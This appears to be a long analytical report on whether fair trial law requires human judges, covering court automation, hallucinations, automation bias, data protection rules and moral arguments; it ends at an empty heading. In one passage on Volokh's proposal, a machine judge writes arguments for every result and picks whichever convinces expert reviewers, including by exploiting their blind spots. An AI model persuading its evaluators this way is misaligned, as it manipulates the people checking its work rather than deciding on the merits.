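# Human Judges and Automated Decisions: Human Rights Principles for Courts and Tribunals

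## What is automated in courts and agencies, and what is asked of it

Courts, tribunals and public agencies use software to register, sort and summarise cases about people's rights, to draft documents for them, and in a few places to decide them. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score, recommendation or draft that a human decision-maker uses to make one. The term covers both a short program that checks whether an appeal arrived on time and the chatbots some judges now use to write. Because the cases concern people's liberty, income or family life, the systems must respect the right to a fair trial, meaning a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time by a competent, independent and impartial tribunal.

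Judges in courts make judicial decisions. Bodies that are not courts, such as benefits agencies and appeals tribunals, make quasi-judicial decisions when they apply law to facts to decide someone's rights or duties. These bodies often handle many similar claims, which makes automation attractive. The sums may be small, but people who bring small claims may depend heavily on the result, as Satterthwaite (2025) points out in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, her report to the UN General Assembly as Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers.

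### One appeal, from filing to ruling

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency stops a woman's disability payments because it concludes from her medical file that she can work. The agency's decision is quasi-judicial, and so is the ruling of the tribunal that hears her appeal. If she loses there, she may be able to appeal to a court on a point of law.

Her appeal arrives on paper as a form, some doctors' letters and a few payslips, and scanning software turns the pages into searchable text. *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the legal scholars Veronika Fikfak and Laurence Helfer, lists six functions that software could perform in human rights cases: this kind of digitisation, fixed calculations, guidance through a decision tree, summary and translation, the grouping of similar cases, and prediction. The list was written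 with international bodies such as the European Court of Human Rights in mind, but a domestic benefit appeal passes through much the same stages.

The tribunal must then decide whether she appealed in time. Suppose the law allows one month. A program can subtract one date from another and reject anything late, treating everyone identically, but someone has to choose the date it counts from. If it counts from the date printed on the agency's letter, and the letter took three weeks to reach her, she has about a week left. Another reading of the same law might give her the full month. A program that has only two dates to work from also can't allow for a stay in hospital.

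Once the appeal is filed, software can group it with similar ones. If several hundred people lost their payments after the same change to the medical test, the tribunal can hear one appeal first and apply the answer to the rest. Related tools rank incoming cases by urgency or route them to the right court. In Brazil, the Supreme Court's VICTOR system helps assess whether appeals are admissible. Satterthwaite, citing a 2020 article, reports that this assessment takes a person 44 minutes on average and VICTOR a couple of seconds. An appeal placed in the wrong queue may wait for months, and the appellant may have no meaningful way to challenge an administrative step of this kind.

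The tribunal member who hears the case may start from a summary of the file written by software. If the summary leaves out or plays down part of the evidence, the member may disregard that evidence. It might, for example, omit the doctor's statement that the appellant cannot stand for more than ten minutes. Other software might estimate her chance of winning from the results of earlier appeals. Speech recognition can transcribe the hearing, and a language model can then search for earlier rulings and draft the decision.

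Finally, software could issue the ruling itself. Satterthwaite reports that some states have begun to use, or are considering, automated decisions under a judge's supervision for high-volume matters such as air passengers' complaints.

### Rules, predictions and generated text

The software at these stages works in three different ways, each prone to different mistakes. Fixed-rule software applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as "reject if more than a month has passed." Anyone with access to the code can trace a result back to the rule, so a wrong result usually comes from an error in the rule or in the data entered.

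To build a statistical prediction system, developers give a program thousands of past appeals with their features (age, diagnosis, type of work) and outcomes. The program adjusts the weight of each feature until its estimates fit those outcomes as closely as possible, and then produces a score for each new appeal. If the system is well calibrated, about seven in ten appeals with a score of 0.7 succeed. The score is at best indirect evidence of whether a particular appellant meets the legal test. Fikfak and Helfer's Verfassungsblog article identifies two further weaknesses. Predictions tend to reproduce earlier outcomes, which is awkward for a court that is supposed to develop the law as conditions change. Unbalanced data also skew predictions, a problem in early studies of the Strasbourg court, where cases against Ukraine were over-represented.

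A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers, summaries and drafts on request. It builds a text piece by piece, adding a likely continuation each time, which may not be true. False content that a model presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist, is usually called a hallucination. Satterthwaite cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, less often than general-purpose models. Newer tools may well do better.

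Generative AI projects now outnumber predictive ones in Brazil's courts. *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), an inventory by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, lists 82 generative projects, 57 predictive ones and 17 that combine the two. The courts had 92 projects in regular use.

### Support for a decision, or the decision itself

A decision-support system leaves the decision to a human, who may accept, change or reject its output. A solely automated decision has no meaningful human involvement, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as meaningful. If the time-limit program rejects the woman's appeal and nobody looks at it, she has received a solely automated decision, even though no one would call it a judgment. She is not much better off if a tribunal member signs forty drafts in a morning, including hers, without opening the files.

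It matters a good deal whether a judge decides a case before or after a language model proposes an answer. Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed Brazilian judges and their assistants about this. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a judge in São Paulo, reads and decides the case before a language model writes a draft from one of his own templates. He refuses to discuss the merits with the model beforehand because he thinks that would bias him. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, who took on a civil court with a very heavy and repetitive caseload, sometimes enters only a general prompt in repetitive cases. He and his staff then check the result against the file and consider whether it took the right approach. Both judges use AI as decision support, but in these cases of Corcioli's the model makes the first proposal.

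The order matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. One assistant told Galf that a colleague was producing much more work with AI, but with errors, and that the judge above them did not review the drafts closely. The assistant had also come across a ruling that named witnesses who had never been part of the case, which was corrected only after one of the parties objected. This is one anonymous account, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

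People also wrongly reject accurate recommendations, which Fikfak and Helfer, in the Verfassungsblog article, call discounting bias. They report that training, disclosures and cautionary instructions have had limited success in reducing such biases.

Human oversight means that a person has both the power and the practical ability to understand, correct or override a system's output. The practical ability is harder to secure. Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge who discourages her staff from using AI, gave Galf one reason for this. She knows each of her assistants' weaknesses, so she knows where to look when she reviews their work, but a language model's text can seem fine throughout and still contain something made up.

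### Backlogs and the spread of AI

Delay is the main pressure behind automation, and Brazil is an extreme case. In June 2026 Edson Fachin, who heads both the Supreme Court and the National Council of Justice, cited 75 million cases in defending the use of AI in the courts, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). In a survey covered by Linkezine's *Sobrecarga é o maior desafio do Judiciário para 96% dos juízes brasileiros* (2026), 96 per cent of the country's judges called overload one of the judiciary's main challenges. Elsewhere, people may wait in jail for their cases to be heard. Satterthwaite notes that about a third of the world's prisoners are in pretrial detention.

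AI is also more widespread in Brazil's courts than in the rest of its government. By July 2026, 94 per cent of judicial bodies used it, against 59 per cent of federal and state public bodies and 27 per cent of municipal administrations, according to *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026). These figures count institutions, so they reveal little about how many judges use the tools or for what.

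The figure that writers repeat most often about individual users comes from a 2023 UNESCO survey. UNESCO (2024) reported that 44 per cent of "judicial operators" already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, while only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. More than 500 people in 96 countries responded, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. *UNESCO Draft Guidelines for AI use in Courts and Tribunals for Comments* (Tse, 2024) makes clear that judicial operators include prosecutors and lawyers, so the 44 per cent is not a figure for judges alone.

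A newer, narrower survey from December 2025 covered US federal judges. Researchers at Northwestern University drew a random sample of 502 judges, of whom 112 replied. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that 5.4 per cent used AI tools in their judicial work daily, 17 per cent weekly, 19.6 per cent monthly and 19.6 per cent rarely, while 38.4 per cent had never used them. The headline figure of 61.6 per cent therefore includes many judges who rarely use the tools. Legal research was the most common use, at 30 per cent, and 45.5 per cent said their court administration provided no AI training, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). With 112 replies, sampling error could shift the overall figure by about nine percentage points either way. The low response rate is a bigger concern,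 because judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

### Four demands, and where they collide

Four demands recur in debates about these systems: transparency, expertise, efficiency and a human decision-maker. This grouping is informal. Satterthwaite makes all four at different points in her report. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals* proposes eight principles for the Australian state's courts, including privacy and access to justice. The European charter summarised in the Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles* includes the principles of non-discrimination and "under user control".

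Transparency means that people know that a court or agency used a system, and how. In the Verfassungsblog article, Fikfak and Helfer say the public should learn in general terms how a tribunal chose and vetted a tool and why it trusts the results. They say the parties to a case should also learn which type of tool the tribunal used and whether it accepted, modified or rejected the tool's recommendation. In Brazil, however, only 5.5 per cent of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*.

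Disclosure to the parties could also put pressure on the judge. A tribunal member who has to record that she rejected a recommendation may feel obliged to defend the rejection, whereas accepting it seems to need no defence. Satterthwaite reports a related UNESCO concern that judges' reasons could turn into explanations of why they did not follow the system. That would damage the reasoned decision, which states the facts and law behind it so that the parties can understand and challenge it.

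Expertise covers a legally competent tribunal, judges who understand the tools they use, and technical specialists in the design of those tools. It takes time and money, so it competes with efficiency. One team of five needed 13 months just to gather and digitise the law for an assistant that deals only with housing repairs in New York City. Buying expertise from a company may be quicker but can reduce transparency. Satterthwaite writes that US courts have admitted evidence from ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system, in 200 criminal cases, while its developers invoked trade secrets to withhold the source code.

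Justice requires efficiency, meaning judgment within a reasonable time, and this conflicts most directly with careful checking. If a clerk has to repeat VICTOR's assessment to verify it, the appeal again takes 44 minutes of the clerk's time. If clerks fully check one appeal in ten, the average falls to about four and a half minutes, but nine appellants in ten get no human check. Satterthwaite calls this problem the myth of verification, and adds that some systems do not permit such a check because a judge cannot see whether flawed data shaped the result.

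People who demand a human decision-maker want a person to decide the case, not merely sign the decision. Senior judges in England and Wales have adopted a version of this demand in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026, under which AI is to "support but not replace" judicial decision-making. Satterthwaite goes further and treats access to a human judge as part of the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, but that reading of the fair trial treaties needs its own argument. Human judges are also scarce, and an appellant whose payments have stopped must go without them while waiting for a judge. Satterthwaite acknowledges that many people in Brazil think a tool that speeds up adjudication is worth its risks.

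## Whether fair trial law requires a human judge

Satterthwaite's claim that people have a right to a human judge rests on treaties that do not mention human judges. The two most relevant are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty with more than 170 member states, and the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe. The drafters assumed that judges would be human, and lawyers now disagree about whether the treaties guarantee this.

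### The treaty texts

Under Article 14 of the Covenant, everyone who faces a criminal charge or whose rights and obligations are at stake in "a suit at law" is entitled to a fair, public hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Article 6 of the Convention gives nearly the same right in cases involving criminal charges or "civil rights and obligations", but it omits the word "competent" and adds that the hearing must take place within a reasonable time. The Convention has no provisions directly on AI, according to The Irish Times' *Consequences of making AI central to legal decision-making 'terrifying'* (2024), which also reports that Marko Bošnjak, then president of the European Court of Human Rights, discussed the challenges of AI that year.

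*General Comment No. 32* (2007) is the fullest official reading of article 14. It comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors whether states comply with the Covenant, although it does not bind them as the Covenant does. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind the states concerned, and the Court's *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024) summarises them.

The Committee counts disputes over social security benefits as suits at law, so article 14 would protect the woman whose disability payments stopped. In such disputes a tribunal must decide "at least at one stage of the proceedings". Even if only humans can form a tribunal, a state could apparently let software take the first decision on her benefits, provided a tribunal could reconsider it. States have less room in criminal cases, because the Committee regards any conviction by a body that is not a tribunal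 as incompatible with the Covenant.

The European Court of Human Rights defines a tribunal largely by its function. A tribunal decides matters on the basis of legal rules, follows a prescribed procedure, and makes binding decisions. It need not be an ordinary court. A Greek committee for forestry disputes has qualified, and so has the Court of Arbitration for Sport. A body that only gives advice does not qualify, even if the authorities nearly always follow the advice. This part of the definition would not exclude a machine whose rulings were binding.

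### A machine judge, element by element

The best textual argument for requiring a human judge rests on competence. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the Strasbourg court held that the notion of a tribunal implies judges chosen on merit, with both technical competence and moral integrity. A state could test software for technical competence much as it examines candidates for the bench. Moral integrity is harder to apply to software, because its inability to take a bribe is not a principled refusal. But the case concerned irregular appointments of human judges, so it would be a stretch to treat the court's wording as a ruling on machines.

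The Committee's account of independence is mostly about the appointment, security of tenure, pay, pensions, promotion and dismissal of human judges. A machine needs none of these protections, but the reason for them still applies, because the Committee considers a court that the executive can control or direct incompatible with an independent tribunal. A justice ministry that could retrain or replace a machine judge overnight would have more control over it than any power of dismissal gives over a human judge. A state that wanted a machine court would therefore need strict rules on who may alter the system, and some way for outsiders to verify that nobody else had altered it.

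A Polish dispute shows that this problem also arises when the judges are human. In February 2025 a Warsaw court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about the software that assigns cases to Polish judges at random. The authorities had not published its source code, and outsiders could not easily tell whether anyone could manipulate it. Satterthwaite reports that in a single draw the software gave one judge 56 cases and gave others few or none.

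The Committee interprets impartiality as requiring that judges be free of bias and preconceptions about the case, and that the tribunal also appear impartial to a reasonable observer. A machine has no relatives or investments to favour, but it may reproduce prejudice from its training data. Whether a machine would appear impartial could change as people become used to such systems, without any change to the treaty.

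A machine's greatest advantage would be speed. The Committee treats unjustified delay as a form of unfairness in civil cases too. Where chronic underfunding causes the delay, the Committee calls for more money for the courts, as far as possible. That passage, written in 2007, neither endorses nor excludes software as a substitute. However, speed can't make up for other failings. The Council of Europe's overview of human rights principles for AI in the courts cites a 1997 Strasbourg judgment for the rule that courts may not save time by disregarding the parties' right to see and answer the material against them.

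The Committee also expects trials to be oral and public in principle, but allows appeals to proceed on paper. A machine could conduct a public hearing using speech recognition in an open courtroom. Software that only processes a file would not hold a hearing, which is a problem whenever the party has a right to one.

The Committee's criticism of "faceless judges", the anonymous judges some countries have used in terrorism trials, is the closest it comes to recognising a party's right to know who, or what, is judging. But it objected to anonymity along with secret hearings, restrictions on defence lawyers and limits on questioning witnesses, so the criticism is a poor basis for a separate right to see one's judge.

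The Committee requires courts to publish their essential findings, evidence and legal reasoning, with exceptions for cases such as those involving children. A language model can produce a document with all of these. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, mentions experiments in which machines gave equally compelling reasons for opposite results (*Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2025). If he is right, a well-argued machine judgment is weak evidence that the stated reasons produced the outcome.

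The Committee reads article 14 as a guarantee of fair procedure, and it will not normally find a breach because a court got the facts or the law wrong, unless the decision was clearly arbitrary or amounted to a manifest error or denial of justice. Occasional mistakes would therefore not disqualify a machine, but an unfair procedure would still breach article 14 even if the machine made fewer mistakes than human judges. A ruling that relied on an invented precedent might well count as a manifest error, even if a human judge signed it.

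### The argument for an implied right

Satterthwaite presents the right to a human judge as her own view of what the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires, rather than deriving it step by step from the wording of that right. In support, she warns that governments and companies could influence judgments through the design and training of the software. Some of the judges she consulted said that family cases need human understanding, and others said that only a human verdict can guarantee a criminal defendant's dignity. Still others argued that AI cannot give a reasoned decision because it cannot reason.

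The warning about outside influence fits the treaty text best, but it supports protection against interference, which human judges need as well. The dignity argument is moral and needs a link to the text. Zou and Lefley try to supply one in *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). They treat human dignity, including protection from dehumanisation, as a principle for interpreting the Convention. They argue that a litigant whom no human hears or judges is at risk of being dehumanised, and that article 6, read in this light, "strongly suggests" that human judges must remain at the core of the process. The wording is cautious, and the argument persuades only if one accepts both that dignity includes this protection and that it should guide the reading of article 6.

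Satterthwaite extends the right to small claims, arguing that people who depend on the money should not have to forfeit human adjudication. General Comment 32 supports her view to some extent, because it requires courts to handle similar cases in similar proceedings and states to have objective and reasonable grounds for setting up special procedures for some categories of case. But a low sum might be such a ground, since many countries already have simplified procedures for small claims.

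The Committee's rules for customary and religious courts may be a closer model. These courts can issue binding judgments only in minor matters and must meet basic fair trial requirements. State courts must validate their judgments, and the parties must be able to challenge them in a procedure that satisfies article 14. If a machine court for small claims followed the same rules, a human court would validate its judgments and hear challenges to them. That might satisfy a right of "access to a human judge", as Satterthwaite puts it in her general statement of the right, but it would not satisfy a right to have a human decide the case from the start.

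Vos has changed his mind about whether fair trial law requires a human judge. In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (2024), he doubted that article 6 does, because AI might one day be demonstrably fair and impartial. Six months later he concluded that an AI is "probably not" an independent or impartial tribunal, though he said he could see both sides. He argued that training dictates a machine's responses, but conceded that upbringing and education shape human judges similarly. For him the crucial difference is that machines have no emotions and cannot actually show mercy or sympathy.

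That may be a good reason to want human judges. It is less convincing as a reading of "independent and impartial", because neither word, as the Committee explains them, involves mercy, and a judge with no sympathy for anyone could still be impartial.

Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (2026), argues that both treaties implicitly require human adjudication and that lawmakers should make the requirement explicit. His list of supporters includes the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which said in 2021 that a right to a human judge "should be guaranteed" at all stages of proceedings. Such calls suggest a growing consensus that the law should require a human judge, but they are weaker evidence that it already does, because people would not need to campaign for a right that the treaties plainly contained. Farooqui also says that Marcin Górski, a Polish legal scholar,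 thinks an algorithmic court could never be truly independent, but Górski's essay argues the opposite.

### Górski and the duty to examine a case

Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, finds machine judges no worse than human ones on independence. He argues that independence means nobody interferes with a decision, not that the decision is unaffected by the material the judge has absorbed. Legal training, culture and prejudice "program" human judges too. A government might tamper with an algorithm, but it might also pressure a judge, and the remedy in both cases is to protect the decision from interference.

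Górski suggests that machines might be more transparent than judges, because experts can inspect the data behind an algorithm but nobody can inspect a judge's mind. This argument is weaker now, because developers of large language models rarely publish their training data, and the data alone would not reveal why a model decided a particular case as it did.

Górski's objection concerns fairness. Under Strasbourg case law, a court must truly hear the parties by conducting "a proper examination of the submissions, arguments and evidence". In *Cupiał v. Poland*, for example, the Strasbourg court criticised national courts that had made no effort to analyse an issue the applicant had raised. Górski stresses that this duty is separate from the duty to give reasons, since a court can write a polished judgment without having examined the case.

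He gives three reasons why AI would fall short. First, it could not adapt its reading of the law as society changes. In free speech cases, for instance, courts must judge whether criticism went beyond the generally accepted limits of exaggeration, which requires a subtle sense of what the public tolerates. Second, AI would struggle with evidence, because nobody can define in advance what evidence a dispute will produce. Third, it could not act as a branch of government, judging when to intervene against a failing legislature or executive and when to hold back.

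Górski plays down technical constraints in his abstract, but much of his argument depends on them, and he limits his 2023 conclusion to AI "in its current state of development". His objection about evidence has weakened most since then. He had in mind a system that works with a closed set of data. A language model in 2026 can read the benefit appellant's form, her doctors' letters and her payslips without anyone having designed it for her case. It can detect contradictions between two letters and respond to each of her arguments. Satterthwaite reports that some judges already use AI to summarise and search vast quantities of evidence. The models make mistakes, some of them hard to spot, but Górski says that many humans cannot assess evidence properly either. The remaining objection concerns error rates, which only testing can establish.

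The point about social change still partly holds. A current model has learned from a great deal of recent public argument and can search for more, so it can probably describe how people would take a particular insult. But when opinion is divided, a court has to decide where the limit should lie, and knowing what people think does not settle that. Judges in common law countries also told Satterthwaite they worried that a system trained on past decisions would stop the law from developing.

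Górski's argument about the separation of powers holds up best, because it doesn't depend on how capable the machine is. Suppose a government refuses to pay a benefit that the law guarantees. A court that orders it to pay relies on its authority as a separate branch of the state, and its judges answer for the order. A model would not gain that authority by becoming more capable. A constitution could try to confer it, but some person or body would still have to control the machine, and would then hold much of the court's power. The argument is strong against a machine constitutional court but much weaker when the dispute is over an unpaid phone bill.

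The duty to examine a case is also ambiguous. It could mean taking account of everything relevant in the case, which a good enough machine could do, or it could mean that a person must listen to the parties, which would rule out any machine, however advanced. The European Court of Human Rights has not had to choose between these meanings, because every court it has criticised for failing in this duty was made up of people.

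Górski makes an exception for orders to pay outstanding and undisputed invoices. Stuff's *Why AI shouldn't decide simple court cases* (2026) objects to such exceptions. It argues that deciding which cases are simple is itself a human judgment, and that a dispute over compensation or benefits may look straightforward on paper but have serious consequences for the claimant. On this view, such exceptions would create two-tier justice, in which only some citizens get the hearing that article 6 guarantees them.

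That objection is stronger against a broad category of "simple cases" than against Górski's narrow one. If nobody disputes a debt, a court has little to examine. But a debtor who says nothing has not necessarily agreed, since she may never have received the claim or may not have understood it. The exception is defensible only if she can easily reopen the case. Once she does, the case is disputed and falls outside the exception.

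### Laws on solely automated decisions

Data protection law deals with automated decisions more directly than the fair trial treaties do. France's 1978 data protection act originally contained two rules on decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. A court could not base such a decision on automated processing that profiled the person or their personality, even if a human judge also considered the case. Public authorities and private bodies could use such profiling, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The rule for courts covered only profiling, so a program that calculated interest on a debt would not have breached it. Amended versions of both rules are now in article 47 of the act.

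According to Vos, article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, appears to originate in the French act. The European version gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and it has no separate rule for courts. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Because of the last exception, article 22 would not stop a parliament from creating an automated small claims court. Opponents would have to rely on fair trial law instead. In a 2025 thesis, Deputat describes an emerging "right to human involvement", examines how far it reaches in the light of article 22, and asks whether it could change how courts interpret the right to a fair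 trial in article 6.

The word "solely" leaves it unclear who made the decision when software produces a score and a human then acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

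The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would escape article 22 by not having refused the loan itself, and the lender usually could not explain a score that someone else had calculated. The court also held that article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people do not have to invoke it individually.

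The judgment was about a private company and a loan, but its reasoning could apply to public bodies. Suppose software gives the disability claimant a low score for eligibility, and an official routinely refuses everyone below a threshold. The official would seem to draw strongly on the score. It is less certain that the judgment covers a draft ruling by a language model, which contains no probability and may cite evidence that the reader can check. The court also did not say how much reliance is too much, so national courts have to work that out from the facts.

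UK law has since become more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR, which both of Vos's speeches discuss, with four new articles. They allow most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation informs people about the decision, lets them make representations and contest it, and gives them access to human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so they would still cover a decision on disability payments that uses medical records. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so token involvement does not exempt a decision from these rules.

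The European Commission proposed changes to article 22 in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would turn the right into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The changes would make little difference to courts, because they would normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which would remain. The EU AI Act does not ban systems that help judges. The Council of Europe reports that the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which may include those in courts, now start in December 2027.

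### The human who signs

Marc Clément, a presiding judge at the administrative tribunal in Lyon, thinks that authorities can easily get around such rules. Vos heard him speak in Switzerland in 2024 and reported his argument in the lecture a week later. A machine does the calculations and "advises" an official, who then signs a schedule of many decisions at once, so that formally a human has decided each of them. Clément argued that as machines improve, economic pressure will prevent officials from questioning their results. He did not want to stop public authorities from using AI, and thought that stopping them would be impossible.

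An official who has to approve 400 benefit decisions in a working day of seven and a half hours has about 67 seconds for each. She might notice a missing page in that time, but she could not read a medical file. If she tried, the backlog would grow and her managers would ask her to explain it.

Existing law offers more protection here than the objection suggests. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. On that reading, the schedule of 400 signatures already breaches article 22 unless an exception applies. SCHUFA supports this reading. The main obstacle is proof, because a claimant sees only one letter with one signature and would need records of how long officials spend on each case and how often they depart from the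 recommendation.

Under Article 6, Strasbourg's rule about advisory bodies depends on who has the formal power to decide. Applied to software, it implies that a judge who accepts every recommendation is still the tribunal, because only her decision is binding. Vos asked in 2024 whether anyone could say that such a tribunal lacked independence and impartiality. The duty to examine the parties' submissions is a better basis for a complaint because it concerns what the court did with the case. A judge who signs a decision without reading the file may breach this duty even though she is human.

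A firm legal right to a human judge would not solve the problem that worries Vos most either. He expects judges to come under pressure to accept a machine's output, perhaps after a second machine has confirmed it, because checking the output uses up so much of the time the machine saves.

### What the courts have not decided

No international court appears to have ruled on whether a machine can be a tribunal. Farooqui wrote in 2026 that European courts had not yet dealt with an AI judge. In early December 2026, the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 6 Civil* page listed three recent cases. None were about AI, but such a short list is weak evidence.

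The closest Strasbourg cases concern software used by prosecutors or for court filings, not software that replaces the judge. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), prosecutors had searched a large collection of data with software, and the defendants complained that they could not see all of it. The Strasbourg court thought that refusing access to some of the material raised a fair trial issue. It found no violation, partly because the prosecutors did not know what was in the full collection either, and partly because the defendants had never formally sought a court order for access. It did find a violation in *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), where the applicant had filed on paper because of faults in the electronic filing platform and France's highest civil court ignored those practical obstacles. Human judges made that mistake, but a program that rejects appeals automatically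 could easily make it too.

New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reports a speech in which Vos raised the issue of consent again, asking when a person or business should be able to agree to a machine-made judicial decision. Case law on arbitration offers some guidance. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the Strasbourg court considered two athletes whose disputes had gone to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The skater had no real choice but to accept arbitration, since refusing would have put her career in international competition at risk. The footballer had a choice, but he had not unequivocally agreed to a panel that lacked independence and impartiality. Both were therefore entitled to the safeguards of article 6.

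By analogy, a litigant could probably agree to have a machine decide the case, but the agreement would have to be given freely and clearly. Vos has suggested that people with injury claims might prefer a machine to a two-year wait for a human judge. Someone who needs the money now and faces that wait may not be choosing freely, and the state would be responsible for the delay.

When a case reaches Strasbourg, the judges will be able to argue for either answer. They read the Convention in the light of present-day conditions, so a practice its drafters thought normal can later become a violation. The court could use the same method to make the drafters' assumption that judges are human an explicit requirement, or it could treat that assumption as a feature of 1950 with no legal force. A ruling could also clarify whether a full appeal to a human court makes up for a machine's decision at first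 instance. The treaty contains no evidence of how often machines get cases wrong or how carefully people check them. If the court did hold that every tribunal must include a human, it would next have to decide how much of the work that human must do.

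## Moral arguments for and against human decision-makers

Even if fair trial law does not require a human judge, people can still ask whether it should. Suppose two separated parents disagree about which of them their four-year-old daughter should live with. The court offers them a machine's ruling today, which we assume would be correct, or a human judge's ruling in two years. A parent who prefers to wait needs a reason other than the risk of a mistake.

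Many arguments for human judges rest on things that machines do badly, so these arguments would fail if machines improved. A few would hold even if machines never made mistakes. Defenders of human judges often confuse the two kinds.

### Judging the output

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) starts from the view that people want judges to make sound decisions and explain them well. In his view, the test of a sound legal opinion is whether it persuades expert readers who don't know who wrote it. He argues that if a machine's opinions persuade such readers at least as often as human judges' opinions do, people should accept the machine as a judge, regardless of how it arrives at them.

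Volokh's test might have the machine and ten ordinary judges write opinions in the same ten cases. Ten experts would then read the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The machine only has to match the average of the people it would replace, so one replacing supreme court justices faces a higher bar than one replacing trial judges. Praise for an opinion's craft wouldn't count unless the expert was also persuaded. Volokh wants a separate test for disputed facts, using cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later.

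Volokh suggests that a court begin by using the machine to draft opinions for its judges. If they almost never had to change the drafts, the court could let the machine decide cases without checking every decision, much as a law firm stops checking every brief when an associate becomes a partner. He also suggests trying machines in arbitration between businesses that agree to it. He accepts that American courts would generally need constitutional authority for machine judges, and he considers hacking a serious practical danger.

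Experts can find a wrong answer persuasive. Volokh rightly replies that we already rely on fallible evaluators to choose human judges. But his machine would write an argument for each possible result and pick the most persuasive, so it would select whatever convinces the panel, including arguments that exploit the panel's blind spots. Human candidates do some of this too, though less thoroughly.

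The test works poorly for custody cases. A panel can check whether an opinion states the law correctly, but it can't tell which home would be better for the child. The court will rarely find out either, because the child lives under only one of the two arrangements. Cox (2026) argues more generally that uncertainty about what is morally right undermines a central part of the case for machine judges. A parent told that the machine's ruling is correct may fairly ask how anyone knows. This objection concerns the evidence for the machine, so better evidence could answer at least some of it.

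### Being heard by someone who can understand

According to the argument from dignity, a machine's ruling can wrong a person even when it is correct. Tamez and Symons observe in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that philosophers and lawyers have tended in recent decades to tie dignity to the intrinsic value of each person. On this view, if a court is going to take a child away from a parent, it must treat that parent as a person. This requires a decision-maker who can understand what the loss would mean to her, which a machine can't do. Zou and Lefley's reading of article 6 relies on a similar argument.

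Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026 that AI lacks the ability to empathise with people and their failings, and that in judging, "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important" (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, 2026). Chief Justice Peter Quinlan of Western Australia similarly worries that AI's lack of conscious experience could make law "inhuman" (Neilson, *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*, 2026).

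Empathy could matter for two reasons. It may help a judge decide well, for example by letting her see that a mother who contradicted herself in the witness box was frightened rather than lying. On this view, a machine that could tell fear from dishonesty without empathy would do just as well. Or the court may owe the mother empathy whether or not it improves accuracy, in which case greater accuracy could not make up for its absence. Sumption appears to hold both views. He also predicts that people will accept an unwelcome decision less readily from a machine, but that is a claim about public attitudes that surveys can test.

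The best reply is that human courts often fail to provide the understanding that the argument requires. Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) jokes that an AI judge has never described someone without a lawyer as "tiresome". It portrays the human judge as tired, slow and unable to prove that he has read all the papers. The text is an edited speech that opened a debate at a media law conference. Its byline credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "as told to" the media lawyer Zoe McCallum, and a note warns that the views are not necessarily either author's own. McCallum's side had to argue for the robot, and she does not respond to Sumption directly.

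A parent whose judge hasn't read the file has not been meaningfully heard. Such cases show that having a human judge isn't enough to ensure dignity, but they don't show that a machine could provide it. A court could have an officer meet the family and report to a machine that decides the case, but then the person who understood the parent would have no power over the result. Much also depends on how one weighs delay, because a court that leaves a mother uncertain about her child for two years also treats her with little respect.

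### A judge who could be judged

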